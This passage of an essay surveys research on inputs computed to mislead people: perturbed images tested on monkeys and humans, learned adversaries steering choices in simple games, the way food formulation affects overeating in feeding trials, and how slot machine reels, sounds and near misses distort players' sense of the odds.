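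The 21 recording sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. The neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher, because the experimenters were attacking them through an imperfect model. With a change of size 10 (Gaziv and colleagues went up to 30 on the same scale), pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for its most preferred categories. The monkey only had to keep its gaze on the screen, so these recordings don't show whether the pictures looked any different to it.

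Later work extends this control from single sites to many neurons at once. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) subtly altered natural images to push groups of neurons in the primate visual cortex into patterns of activity they had chosen in advance (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

### When a search finds flaws in the model

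Searching a model of human vision can also produce images on which the model and people disagree. To find such images, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained networks, two at a time, and searched for images that the two networks confidently assigned to different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, for 1,008 images in all. The majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87% of the time, whereas each of the four networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network.

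On each image, exactly one of the two networks could match a participant's answer, so the design guaranteed that the networks would average about 50%. Participants did not side with any one network over the others, a result the design did not guarantee. The four networks matched participants' answers more often than chance on images made to divide other pairs. Another 17 networks, not used to make the images, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

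Adversarially trained networks share enough with human vision that some alterations that mislead them also mislead people, but extensive optimization against one of these networks can still produce images that mislead only the network. People also differ from one another, so an image computed to mislead one person may have little effect on another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that people differ in how they see images generated along the boundaries between a network's categories, and it uses a limited amount of behavioural data to fit models to individuals.

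*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) holds that networks are still far less robust than human vision, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The evidence supports only the second claim. People resist alterations computed for networks, but nobody has been able to compute an attack with full access to a human visual system, and the monkey recordings suggest that attacks computed with a closer model of that system would expose more weaknesses. So far, alterations too small to change what a picture shows have biased people only slightly, and the large effects have come from alterations that may change what it shows.

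### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) applied a similar approach to choices in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a game until it could predict a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it play against this model many thousands of times and rewarding it whenever the model did what the experimenters wanted. They then set the adversary against new players. The first network kept track of each player's moves and updated its predictions, so the adversary did not need a separate model of each person.

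In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent for each smiley face. Before every choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't give one square more rewards than the other. The 157 players still chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The adversary placed rewards on the target when it expected the player to choose that square, and placed rewards on the other square when it expected the player not to choose it. For example, some players tended to return to the target after the other square paid nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square at that moment.

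A player would have collected the same 25 rewards by sticking to either square throughout. Her preference for the target was therefore unfounded, but it left her no worse off than preferring the other square would have. It was also a reasonable conclusion from what she had seen. The adversary had misled her by controlling which rewards she saw.

A second task asked people to press a key when they saw one shape and not to press it when they saw another, rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual player. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. These were clearly mistakes, but they were lapses of attention or control, so we can learn little from them about how people rate their options.

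The third game most resembles a con. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units and could invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary, acting as the partner, decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Players were paid according to the units they kept, and one who knew what the program was trained to do would presumably have stopped investing sooner. By that standard, the early repayments were adversarial inputs. The adversary learned to make them because people took them as a sign of good faith.

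Another version used the same method to make both sides' earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap than either the greedy version or the random partner. If a player invested 10 units, for instance, the partner received 30 and gave back about 10, leaving each with 20. This version also steered people, but towards an outcome that many of them might endorse. The success of a learned attack shows that someone can predict and shape a person's behaviour, but it does not by itself show that the person is worse off.

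The attacks also worked less well on learners they were not built for. In simulations of the game with the squares, the adversary trained on human data got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target only 55% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target 58% of the time. Each had reached well over 70% against the learner it was trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push a model into situations its training data did not cover, where the model's predictions about people become unreliable. Ranking systems that learn from users' behaviour can keep collecting data on the situations they create, whereas this adversary was used on real players only after its training was over.

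In all of these experiments, the researchers set the goal, such as naming a picture, pressing the right key or earning a few cents. None tested whether a computed input can make someone value a thing more than she would on reflection. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make him seem more trustworthy, but they tested only whether pictures could seem more like cats, trucks and other physical objects.

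## How food formulation affects how much people eat

Food companies vary a product's sugar, fat, salt or texture, pay people to taste the versions, and keep the ones that score highest for how much people like them and how likely they are to buy them. Nutrition researchers have separately measured how much people eat when they can have as much as they want. In several feeding trials, people ate far more on one diet than on another without rating it as more pleasant. This difference isn't explained by the popular account that companies make food so delicious that people can't stop eating it.

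### The bliss point

Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist, began by studying rations for the US Army and later advised companies such as Campbell Soup, Kraft and PepsiCo. In an interview with Retro Report, he defines the "bliss point" as the combination of sensory qualities at which people like a food most, and recalls testing about eight sugar solutions of different strengths. People like a food more as it gets sweeter, up to a middle level, and less beyond that. Gull chicks' responses to a rod similarly peaked at a middle thickness.

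*The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes how Cadbury Schweppes asked Moskowitz in 2004 for a cherry and vanilla version of Dr Pepper, after customers had rejected an earlier spin-off called Red Fusion. His firm prepared 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, mainly from cherry flavouring, vanilla flavouring and the sweet Dr Pepper syrup. People in four American cities completed 3,904 tastings, an average of 64 per formula, and rested for five minutes between sips. They rated each sample on how much they liked it, how strong it tasted and how likely they were to buy it.

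Moskowitz fits a mathematical model to such scores, which lets him predict how people will respond to a recipe nobody has tasted. The model stands in for the taster, much as a neural network stood in for the viewer when researchers computed misleading images. In the Dr Pepper data, liking rose, levelled off and then fell as the amount of syrup increased. The company could use 1.69 millilitres of syrup instead of 2 without making the drink less appealing, and so save millions of dollars. The tasters' scores concerned liking and buying, not how much of the drink someone would finish.

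Other ideas in the industry deal more directly with how much people eat. Moskowitz noticed that soldiers soon tired of strongly flavoured dishes such as turkey tetrazzini, but could eat a lot of white bread without tiring of it. Food scientists call this sensory-specific satiety, in which a strong, distinct flavour quickly reduces the desire for more of it. According to Moss, it became a guiding principle for processed food, and successful products such as Coca-Cola and Doritos have complex flavours in which no single one dominates. The food scientist Steven Witherly praised Cheetos to Moss for their "vanishing caloric density". His explanation, which is expert opinion rather than an experimental result, was that a puff that melts in the mouth seems to contain no calories, so a person can keep eating.

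Food developers often misjudge what customers will buy. In the 1980s, Frito-Lay lost $52 million on several failed snacks, despite having a research complex with nearly 500 chemists, psychologists and technicians. Customers' purchases determine which products stay on the market. When Oscar Mayer developed a low-fat version of Lunchables, its packaged lunches of crackers, meat and cheese, the trays tasted worse and sold poorly, and the company soon dropped them.

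### Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed

In 2019, the psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues proposed a definition of "hyperpalatable" food that anyone can apply using a nutrition label. A food qualifies if it meets both thresholds in at least one of three pairs (*The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States*). The thresholds for carbohydrate exclude sugar and fibre (*Nutritional value and environmental aspects of high-protein ultra-processed foods*).

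A typical 28-gram bag of plain salted crisps has a label listing 160 kcal, 10 g of fat, 15 g of carbohydrate (including 1 g of fibre and 0.5 g of sugar) and 170 mg of sodium. Fat provides 9 kcal per gram, so it supplies 90 of the 160 kcal.

| Combination | Thresholds | The crisps | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of energy from fat and over 20% from sugar | 56% and 1% | No |
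| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of energy from fat and at least 0.30% sodium by weight | 56% and 0.61% | Yes |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | Over 40% of energy from carbohydrate and at least 0.20% sodium by weight | 34% and 0.61% | No |

The crisps are hyperpalatable because they contain about twice the fat and sodium that the second pair requires. Such a margin is common. Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025) found in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* that hyperpalatable foods in 17 countries exceeded the thresholds by 70 to 229%. Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper can't qualify because the definition does not apply to beverages.

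The thresholds are a hypothesis about what makes food hard to resist, and the evidence for them is preliminary, as *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* acknowledges. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty* calls the concept of hyperpalatability circular because its definition picks out combinations of nutrients linked to overeating. Saying that people overeat these foods because they are hyperpalatable therefore explains nothing unless someone shows separately that the foods taste better.

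The Nova system sorts foods into four groups by the nature, extent and purpose of their processing. Ultra-processed foods are the fourth group, industrial formulations of refined ingredients and additives. Energy density (calories per gram) and nutrient content don't affect the classification, so potatoes fried and salted at home can be hyperpalatable without being ultra-processed, and a low-fat, low-salt factory product can be ultra-processed without being hyperpalatable. The two categories still overlap a great deal. Of 2,665 foods from a British diet survey, *Nutrients or processing* classed 46.8% as hyperpalatable, and about four in five of those were also ultra-processed.

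### Twenty people on a hospital ward

Kevin Hall, then a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the first randomised trial of whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) cites the suggestion that companies engineer these foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties". Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. Staff served each person twice the energy they needed, told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted, and weighed the leftovers. The meals served on the two diets contained about the same energy, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre.

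Participants ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Their ratings of how pleasant the meals were, given after the first bite, differed by only about 5 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. The trial shows that participants ate more on one diet without finding it noticeably more pleasant, but it doesn't show which food they would have picked in a shop, because they had no choice of diet.

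The 508 kcal difference is an average over one set of menus. Participants spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their metabolism, where they ate meals they did not get on other days. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 kcal), so either the dishes or the setting affected the difference. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, though the gap between the diets was still 459 kcal in the second week.

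*A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* regards the trial as a proof of principle, because no population switches between 81% ultra-processed food and none. It also criticizes the trial for moving participants straight from one diet to the other. This criticism is weaker, because Sciarrillo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Diet order affects energy balance in randomized crossover feeding studies*, report from Hall's own laboratory that the order of diets mattered in trials that varied fat and carbohydrate, but not in this one.

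### Why they might have eaten more

Energy density is the most obvious candidate explanation, because Hall and colleagues matched it between the diets only by counting drinks. The ultra-processed meals contained little natural fibre, so the kitchen dissolved a fibre supplement in drinks, and the extra liquid lowered the average energy density. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram, about 85% more than the 1.06 in the unprocessed meals.

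Had people eaten the same weight of food, they would have taken in about 85% more energy from the denser meals. Their energy intake rose by only about a fifth, so they must have made up for much of the difference by eating less food. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the trial, reports that people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but still took in less energy. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, another reanalysis, argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. This sensitivity is real but incomplete, so people who compensate for most of a change in their food can still gain half a kilogram a week.

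Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals about 7 grams a minute faster. Softer food needs less chewing. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (2024) describes a later crossover trial in which people ate 813 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet, a difference its investigators attributed to less chewing.

In a Dutch trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each. Both diets were about 95% ultra-processed and had the same energy density, and people liked them equally. One diet used foods whose texture makes people eat slowly, and the other used foods that people eat fast. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the effect did not fade over the two weeks. The diets also differed in fat, which supplied 22% of the energy in the slow diet and 33% in the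 fast one, but Forde and colleagues report that the nutrients people consumed did not account for the result.

Eating fast could raise intake because a person can swallow a lot of energy before the gut signals fullness. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Hall and colleagues found more of the appetite-suppressing hormone PYY after the unprocessed diet, but they measured it in blood taken while participants were fasting, which doesn't show what happened during a meal. Participants' reports of hunger and fullness did not differ between the diets after the researchers adjusted for the energy eaten.

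Protein may also have contributed. Participants ate the same amount of it on both diets, although it made up slightly less of the ultra-processed food. If people eat until they have had enough protein, they will eat more food when protein makes up less of it. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the 508 kcal difference. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 adults ate two equally palatable ultra-processed diets in a sealed chamber. Raising protein from 13% to 30% of energy cut intake by an average of 196 kcal a day, but participants still ate more than they burned on the higher-protein diet.

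Combining fat and carbohydrate may make people want a food more. In 2018, Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, Dana Small and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to bid money for snacks. Participants bid more for snacks high in both fat and carbohydrate than for snacks with mostly one or the other, even though the snacks were equally familiar, equally liked and equal in calories. This is what one would expect if the combination increased wanting without increasing liking. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, a mixture of the fat and carbohydrate in potato crisps made rats eat as much as the crisps did, but neither ingredient did so alone.

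This mechanism does not obviously explain why some people are heavier than others. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the effect in people of healthy weight but not in people who were overweight or obese. The mechanism also does not explain the ward trial's result unless the ultra-processed dishes combined fat and carbohydrate more evenly, because both diets offered similar amounts of each overall.

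### Separating density from hyperpalatability

Hall's group designed a second trial to find out which properties mattered. Each participant ate four diets for a week each, matched for fat, carbohydrate, protein, sugar, salt and fibre. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) gives the composition of the meals.

| Diet | Energy from ultra-processed food | Energy from hyperpalatable food | kcal per gram, without drinks |
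| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Ultra-processed, low density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 81% | 55% | 1.01 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 80% | 56% | 1.90 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable foods | 88% | 74% | 1.95 |

In an interim analysis of 18 participants, people ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the last diet in the table than on the first. Hall also reports three smaller differences of about 170, 630 and 200 kcal, which add up to 1,000 and so are probably the differences between each row and the next. If so, switching to ultra-processed food while keeping density low added about 170 kcal, raising the density added 630, and adding hyperpalatable foods added 200. Of these three differences, only the 630 kcal one was statistically significant.

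Hall's summary, in an interview with Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action*, fits this reading. He said people did not overeat on the ultra-processed diet that was low in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods, even though it contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. They did overeat on the energy-dense diet with few hyperpalatable foods, though perhaps less than when the diet had more of them.

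The comparison somewhat favours energy density, because the researchers nearly doubled it but raised the share of hyperpalatable food only from 56% to 74%. Even the minimally processed diet got more than half its energy from food that met Fazzino's thresholds, so the trial can't show how much people would eat on a diet with almost no hyperpalatable food.

Participants again reported no significant difference in how pleasant the meals were, which counts against using "hyperpalatable" to describe what happened in this trial. They also ate at about the same speed on all four diets, so people can eat far more without eating faster. But if Hall measured speed in grams per minute, they were taking in calories more quickly on the energy-dense diets. The final results should be more precise, since the trial had enrolled 66 people when it ended in August 2025.

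### Eight weeks at home

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, studied the question outside the laboratory. In their UPDATE trial, 55 overweight or obese adults in England received all their food at home for eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one, with a break between. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide, and participants could eat as much as they liked. About two-thirds of what they normally ate was ultra-processed.

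Participants lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They reported eating 327 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet than on the ultra-processed one, and found cravings easier to control. The order of the diets affected the result. When the researchers compared only the first diet each group ate, the difference in weight loss was larger, at 1.86 percentage points.

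An ultra-processed diet therefore need not cause weight gain. These participants lost weight when they replaced their usual ultra-processed food with ultra-processed food that met the guidelines. The trial also does not isolate the effect of processing, because the minimally processed diet was lower in energy density, as Hall, a co-author, told Liebman.

Participants here favoured the ultra-processed food more than those on the ward had. They rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour and taste, and for delivery and preparation, though their overall ratings of the diets did not differ significantly. Of the twelve people who dropped out, ten left while on the minimally processed diet, two left during the break, and none left while on the ultra-processed diet. A diet that leads people to eat less is of limited use if they find it harder to keep to.

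### Does processing itself matter?

The argument against processing as a cause is that most of the overeating in the experiments can be explained without it. Forde and colleagues found a 369 kcal difference in intake between two diets that were both almost entirely ultra-processed. Hall's group found little or no overeating when ultra-processed food had a low energy density. Population studies link ultra-processed food to obesity and disease, but people who eat a lot of it may also smoke more, exercise less and have lower incomes, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effects of these differences.

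A newer result supports those who defend ultra-processed food as a category. According to SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients*, a team led by DiFeliceantonio gave healthy adults two 300-kcal meals that matched to within 1% in fat, protein, carbohydrate, water and salt. The ultra-processed meal, which included deli turkey, a cookie and instant mashed potato, led to a higher insulin response than the other, which consisted of banana, dried cranberries, cheese and egg. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, adds that people burned slightly more energy after the ultra-processed meal and were slower to switch to burning carbohydrate. So two meals with nearly the same nutrition label can affect the body differently. But the meals' proteins came from different foods, and a difference in insulin over three hours doesn't show that anyone would eat more.

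The feeding trials are small and short. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that they had about 10 to 55 participants and lasted two days to eight weeks. Their results support energy density and texture as causes of overeating more strongly than they support processing itself. Because factories are very good at making food soft, dry and energy-dense, the label "ultra-processed" roughly predicts what people will overeat, but it is a poor guide to what a manufacturer would have to change. If energy density and texture cause most of the overeating, companies could make ultra-processed food that people don't overeat, as Hall's kitchen apparently did.

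### Milkshakes and dopamine

Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, scanned 50 adults before and after a milkshake high in fat and sugar, using the same method that researchers use to measure dopamine responses to drugs. On average they found no significant release of dopamine, and the response varied widely from person to person. People with more body fat did not respond more or less strongly than others. These results do not support the claim, made in many popular accounts, that such foods hijack the brain by releasing a surge of dopamine as addictive drugs do.

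A small pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), did detect dopamine release. The larger study doesn't rule it out, because the method can miss small changes, but it suggests that any effect of a milkshake is well below that of many addictive drugs. The feeding trials' results still stand, since the trials measured what people ate and not their brain responses, but a drug-like surge is a weak explanation for those results.

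### Choosing and stopping

Moskowitz's tastings were about how people choose a snack. In the feeding trials, people mostly ate what the researchers served, and the density and texture of the food affected when they stopped. People can't sense calories directly and probably rely on cues such as bulk, chewing and the time a meal takes. These cues roughly track the energy in vegetables, beans and fruit, but not in cheese puffs. Like a gull with a giant egg, someone eating cheese puffs is relying on a rule that works for the objects their ancestors met.

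Whether eating more is a mistake depends on what the eater wants. A woman who is trying to keep her weight steady but eats an extra 500 kcal a day without noticing has misjudged by her own standard. The Army hired Moskowitz because soldiers in the field were throwing away half-eaten rations and not getting enough calories. Food that is easy to keep eating would be an improvement for them.

The companies' intentions are harder to establish. Moss, who spoke to more than 300 people who had worked in the industry, concluded that companies made a conscious effort to get people hooked. Bob Drane, who led the team that invented Lunchables, later told medical students that marketers formulate products around people's love of sugar, fat and salt, and advertise to "lock in 'heavy users.'" Geoffrey Bible, a former head of Philip Morris, which owned Kraft, instead described competitive pressure, saying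 that if Kraft used less sugar and salt, customers would buy less and a competitor would take the market.

Both accounts are compatible with a company choosing recipes only by their sales. A family that finishes a packet sooner may buy the next one sooner, so a company that keeps its best-selling recipes can end up with the ones people overeat, even if its tasters rated only how much they liked the food. The food is an adversarial input to the extent that eaters' misjudgment helped select it.

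But dense food also has advantages unrelated to appetite. Drane's team put crackers in Lunchables because bread would not stay fresh for the two months the trays spent in warehouses and shop coolers, and they gave up on fresh carrots for a similar reason. Dry food keeps well, and its low water content also makes it dense in calories. To the extent that shops stock dense food because it keeps well, its effect on appetite is accidental, like the beer bottle's effect on jewel beetles. To find out whether overeating also drives sales, one would need to compare sales of recipes that tasters like equally and that cost the same to make and store, but that people overeat to different degrees.

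## How slot machines are built to keep people playing

Researchers can check whether slot machine players have false beliefs about a game, whereas it is hard to say what someone eating cheese puffs believes about the food, or whether that belief is false. Each slot machine game has a design document, called a PAR sheet, that lists the symbols on every reel and the chance of every payout. Anyone who obtains one can compare the true odds with what players see, hear and remember.

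### From the bet to the outcome

In the original mechanical machines, a brake caught each spinning reel at a random moment, and where the reels stopped determined the result. A modern machine settles the result before the reels stop. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) describes a program that runs through about 4.3 billion numbers, at roughly a thousand a second, whether or not anyone is playing. When the player presses the button, the machine takes the program's current position and converts it into a stopping place for each reel. The reels spin and stop there, and the machine either pays for a winning combination, with lights and music, or goes quiet.

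Inge Telnaes patented the step that connects the number to the reel. Telnaes (1984) explains in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* that the reels only display the result and no longer determine it. The program can therefore choose from more numbers than the reel has stops, and the designer can assign many numbers to one stop and few to another. These numbers make up a "virtual reel", which the player never sees.

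### Reels that don't show the odds

Suppose a slot machine has three reels with 22 stops each, and one stop on each reel carries the jackpot symbol. A player watching the reels spin would reasonably put the chance of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 22 × 22 × 22, or 1 in 10,648. But suppose each reel also has 64 virtual stops, with one assigned to the jackpot symbol, five to each of the two blanks beside it, and the remaining 53 shared among the other 19 positions. The window shows three rows, and only the middle one pays.

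| What the player sees | 22 equal stops | 64 weighted stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jackpot symbol on the line, on one reel | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the line, on one reel | 9.1% | 15.6% |
| Jackpot symbols somewhere in the window on all three reels | 1 in 394 | 1 in 197 |
| Jackpot | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |

The weighting makes the jackpot about 25 times rarer, yet all three jackpot symbols appear in the window twice as often.

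The weights are invented, but real machines use similar ones. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) reproduces part of a 72-stop virtual reel with five virtual blanks on each side of the highest-paying symbol, a technique called clustering. It also lists a published PAR sheet for a game with three 64-stop reels and odds of 1 in 262,144. A design sheet in the University of Arizona's *par sheet* describes a game with 22 physical and 64 virtual stops per reel.

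The 1-in-262,144 game didn't need virtual reels to afford its jackpot, although the industry usually defends them as a way to make large jackpots affordable. The game paid only 1,000 credits for a one-credit bet, so its jackpot returned about 0.4% of what players bet. Without virtual reels, a 22-stop machine must pay its top prize about once in 10,648 plays, which limits how big the prize can be. But a 1,000-credit jackpot at those odds would return 9.4% of bets, which a machine could easily afford. Even larger jackpots don't require clustering. Harrigan points out that a designer could put exactly one virtual blank next to each paying symbol.

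Telnaes gave several reasons for his invention, including cheaper manufacture and protection against tampering. He also observed that players distrust big machines with many reels, and that this attitude may influence them more than published odds do. He therefore thought it important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". He chose his design partly because players misjudge their odds, and food companies seldom put such reasoning on record so explicitly.

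When Nevada's regulators considered virtual reels in 1983, the manufacturer Bally objected that they would visually mislead players, but said it would sell such machines if the regulators approved them. A lawyer for IGT, another manufacturer, argued that showing jackpot symbols near the line more often than they really came up was "false advertising". He also said IGT would want to do it if the rules allowed, because it would be a competitive advantage.

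Colin Foster, who worked for a third company, told the hearing that he had visited a casino that was trying out the new reels. His mother-in-law asked which machine to play, and he recommended a nickel machine with a $2,500 jackpot because he thought the casino had made a mistake. On ordinary 22-stop reels with one jackpot symbol each, players would bet about $532 in nickels for every jackpot, so a $2,500 prize would ruin the owner. But these machines had 88 virtual stops per reel, so the visible reels led Foster to a false conclusion even though his reasoning was sound.

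The regulators approved the machines. In 1989, after a separate dispute, they banned programs that first decided a spin had lost and then picked a near-winning combination to display, but they still allowed clustering (Harrigan, 2008, *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*).

Playing for a long time does little to correct a player's beliefs about the odds. Ontario's regulator approved identical-looking versions of the same game with different payback percentages, the share of bets a machine returns over the long run. Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *Government Sanctioned "Tight" and "Loose" Slot Machines*, simulated 2,000 first-time players who each started with $100 and played either an 85% or a 98% version until the money ran out. The typical player's experience did not differ significantly between the two. The averages must have differed a great deal, because $100 covers about $667 in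 bets at an average loss of 15% per bet and about $5,000 at 2%. Most of the benefit of the better machine must therefore go to a few lucky players, and the rest have no way of noticing it.

### Losses disguised as wins

Suppose a player with 1,000 credits bets one credit on each of a machine's 20 paylines. She presses the button and her balance drops to 980. One line pays 5 credits, so its symbols flash and a tune plays as the balance climbs to 985. She has lost 15 credits. If no line had paid, she would have lost 20 and the machine would have stayed silent.

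Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Ontario coined the term "losses disguised as wins" for spins that pay back less than the bet but still set off the machine's winning lights and sounds. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) uses the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania to work through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. A player who bets on one line wins on 5.1% of spins and never has a disguised loss, while a player who bets on all 15 lines wins on 14.2% of spins and has a disguised loss on another 18.4%. With all 15 lines in play, the winning lights and sounds go off on about one spin in three, and more than half of those spins are losses.

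The researchers had students who didn't gamble on slot machines play the game with money they were given, and measured how much each outcome made their palms sweat, a standard sign of arousal. Among the 40 with usable data, disguised losses produced about as strong a response as wins, and both produced a stronger one than ordinary losses. But the students' hearts slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss.

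A player's arousal after a disguised loss, a spin that pays back less than the bet, doesn't show whether the player believes it was a win. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 47 novices to play 200 spins and then estimate how often they had won. Those who had more disguised losses gave higher estimates. When the novices later played while thinking aloud, most called disguised losses wins.

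In a second experiment, reported in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), the Waterloo group gave 96 people who did play slot machines two blocks of 200 spins, one with winning sounds and one without. Each block contained 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 ordinary losses. When asked how many times they had won more than they bet, the players said 36 on average with sound and 33 without. Counting every disguised loss as a win would have given 56, so on average they avoided most of the error, though the sounds made it somewhat worse. Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines*, later replicated the overestimation independently in a large online sample.

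Disguised losses may affect how people bet as well as how many wins they think they had. Leino (2016), in *An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins*, examined a day of about two million bets by 8,636 people on real machines. Players were more likely to bet again after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, though less likely than after a real win. Jones, Nichols and Sundali, in *Behavioral Responses to Losses Disguised as Wins*, analysed 17 million plays and found that gamblers raised their bets after three disguised losses in a row that each returned over 75% of the bet.

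Neither result isolates the effect of the disguise, because a disguised loss also gives back money. Someone who gets 15 of her 20 credits back has more to play with than someone who gets none, and she might carry on even if the machine made no sound. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, separated the two by playing a negative sound after disguised losses while leaving the payment unchanged. People's pauses before their next spin then became more like their pauses after ordinary losses. The usual music is evidently part of what makes a disguised loss feel like a win.

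Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling despite financial loss*, had 132 experienced gamblers play 100 spins with a small, moderate or large number of disguised losses, then measured how long each person kept playing during a losing streak. Participants without gambling problems persisted longest after a small number. Those at higher risk of problems persisted longest after a moderate number, though this group had only 24 people. This suggests that adding as many disguised losses as possible would make some customers quit sooner.

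### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Each spin of a slot machine is independent of the last, so a near miss doesn't show that the player is getting closer, the way a shot that hits the rim does in basketball. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep gambling anyway, and many researchers have taken this for granted.

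The best-known modern evidence that near misses encourage gambling comes from *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). Participants found near misses less pleasant than other losses but wanted to play more after them, which looks like wanting without liking. The effect appeared only when participants had set up the gamble themselves, which suggests they were responding as if practising a skill. Near misses also activated parts of the striatum and insula that responded to winning money.

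Pisklak and colleagues objected that wanting to play more is not the same as playing more, and that the few studies of actual persistence were weak. In one frequently cited experiment, people who saw near misses on 30% of spins kept playing for an average of 10.3 spins after the wins stopped, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 for groups that saw them on 15% and 45%. Individuals varied so much that a few very persistent players could account for the difference. In another experiment, every win during the first phase came straight after a near miss, and with 12 near misses and 9 wins, a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. This gave participants a good reason to continue that casino players don't have.

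Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests on people and pigeons. In the human test, each play cost 5 cents, and one play in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some people saw near misses in place of the wins, and others saw "far misses", in which the first symbol was already wrong. Among the 178 people who played past that point, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Pigeons pecking for food showed no significant difference either.

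This evidence against the near-miss effect is weaker than it first appears. The data from people were only about 2.4 times more likely if near misses had no effect than if they had one. The game was also profitable until the wins stopped, paying an average of 8 cents for every 5 cents spent. A third experiment cast doubt on the method. Pigeons learned that a particular light signalled food and began pecking at it, but even this light did not keep them working once the food stopped coming. A test that fails to detect the effect of such a strong signal could also fail to detect the effect of a near miss. Pisklak and colleagues note that this problem also affects the earlier positive results, since those studies used the same kind of test.

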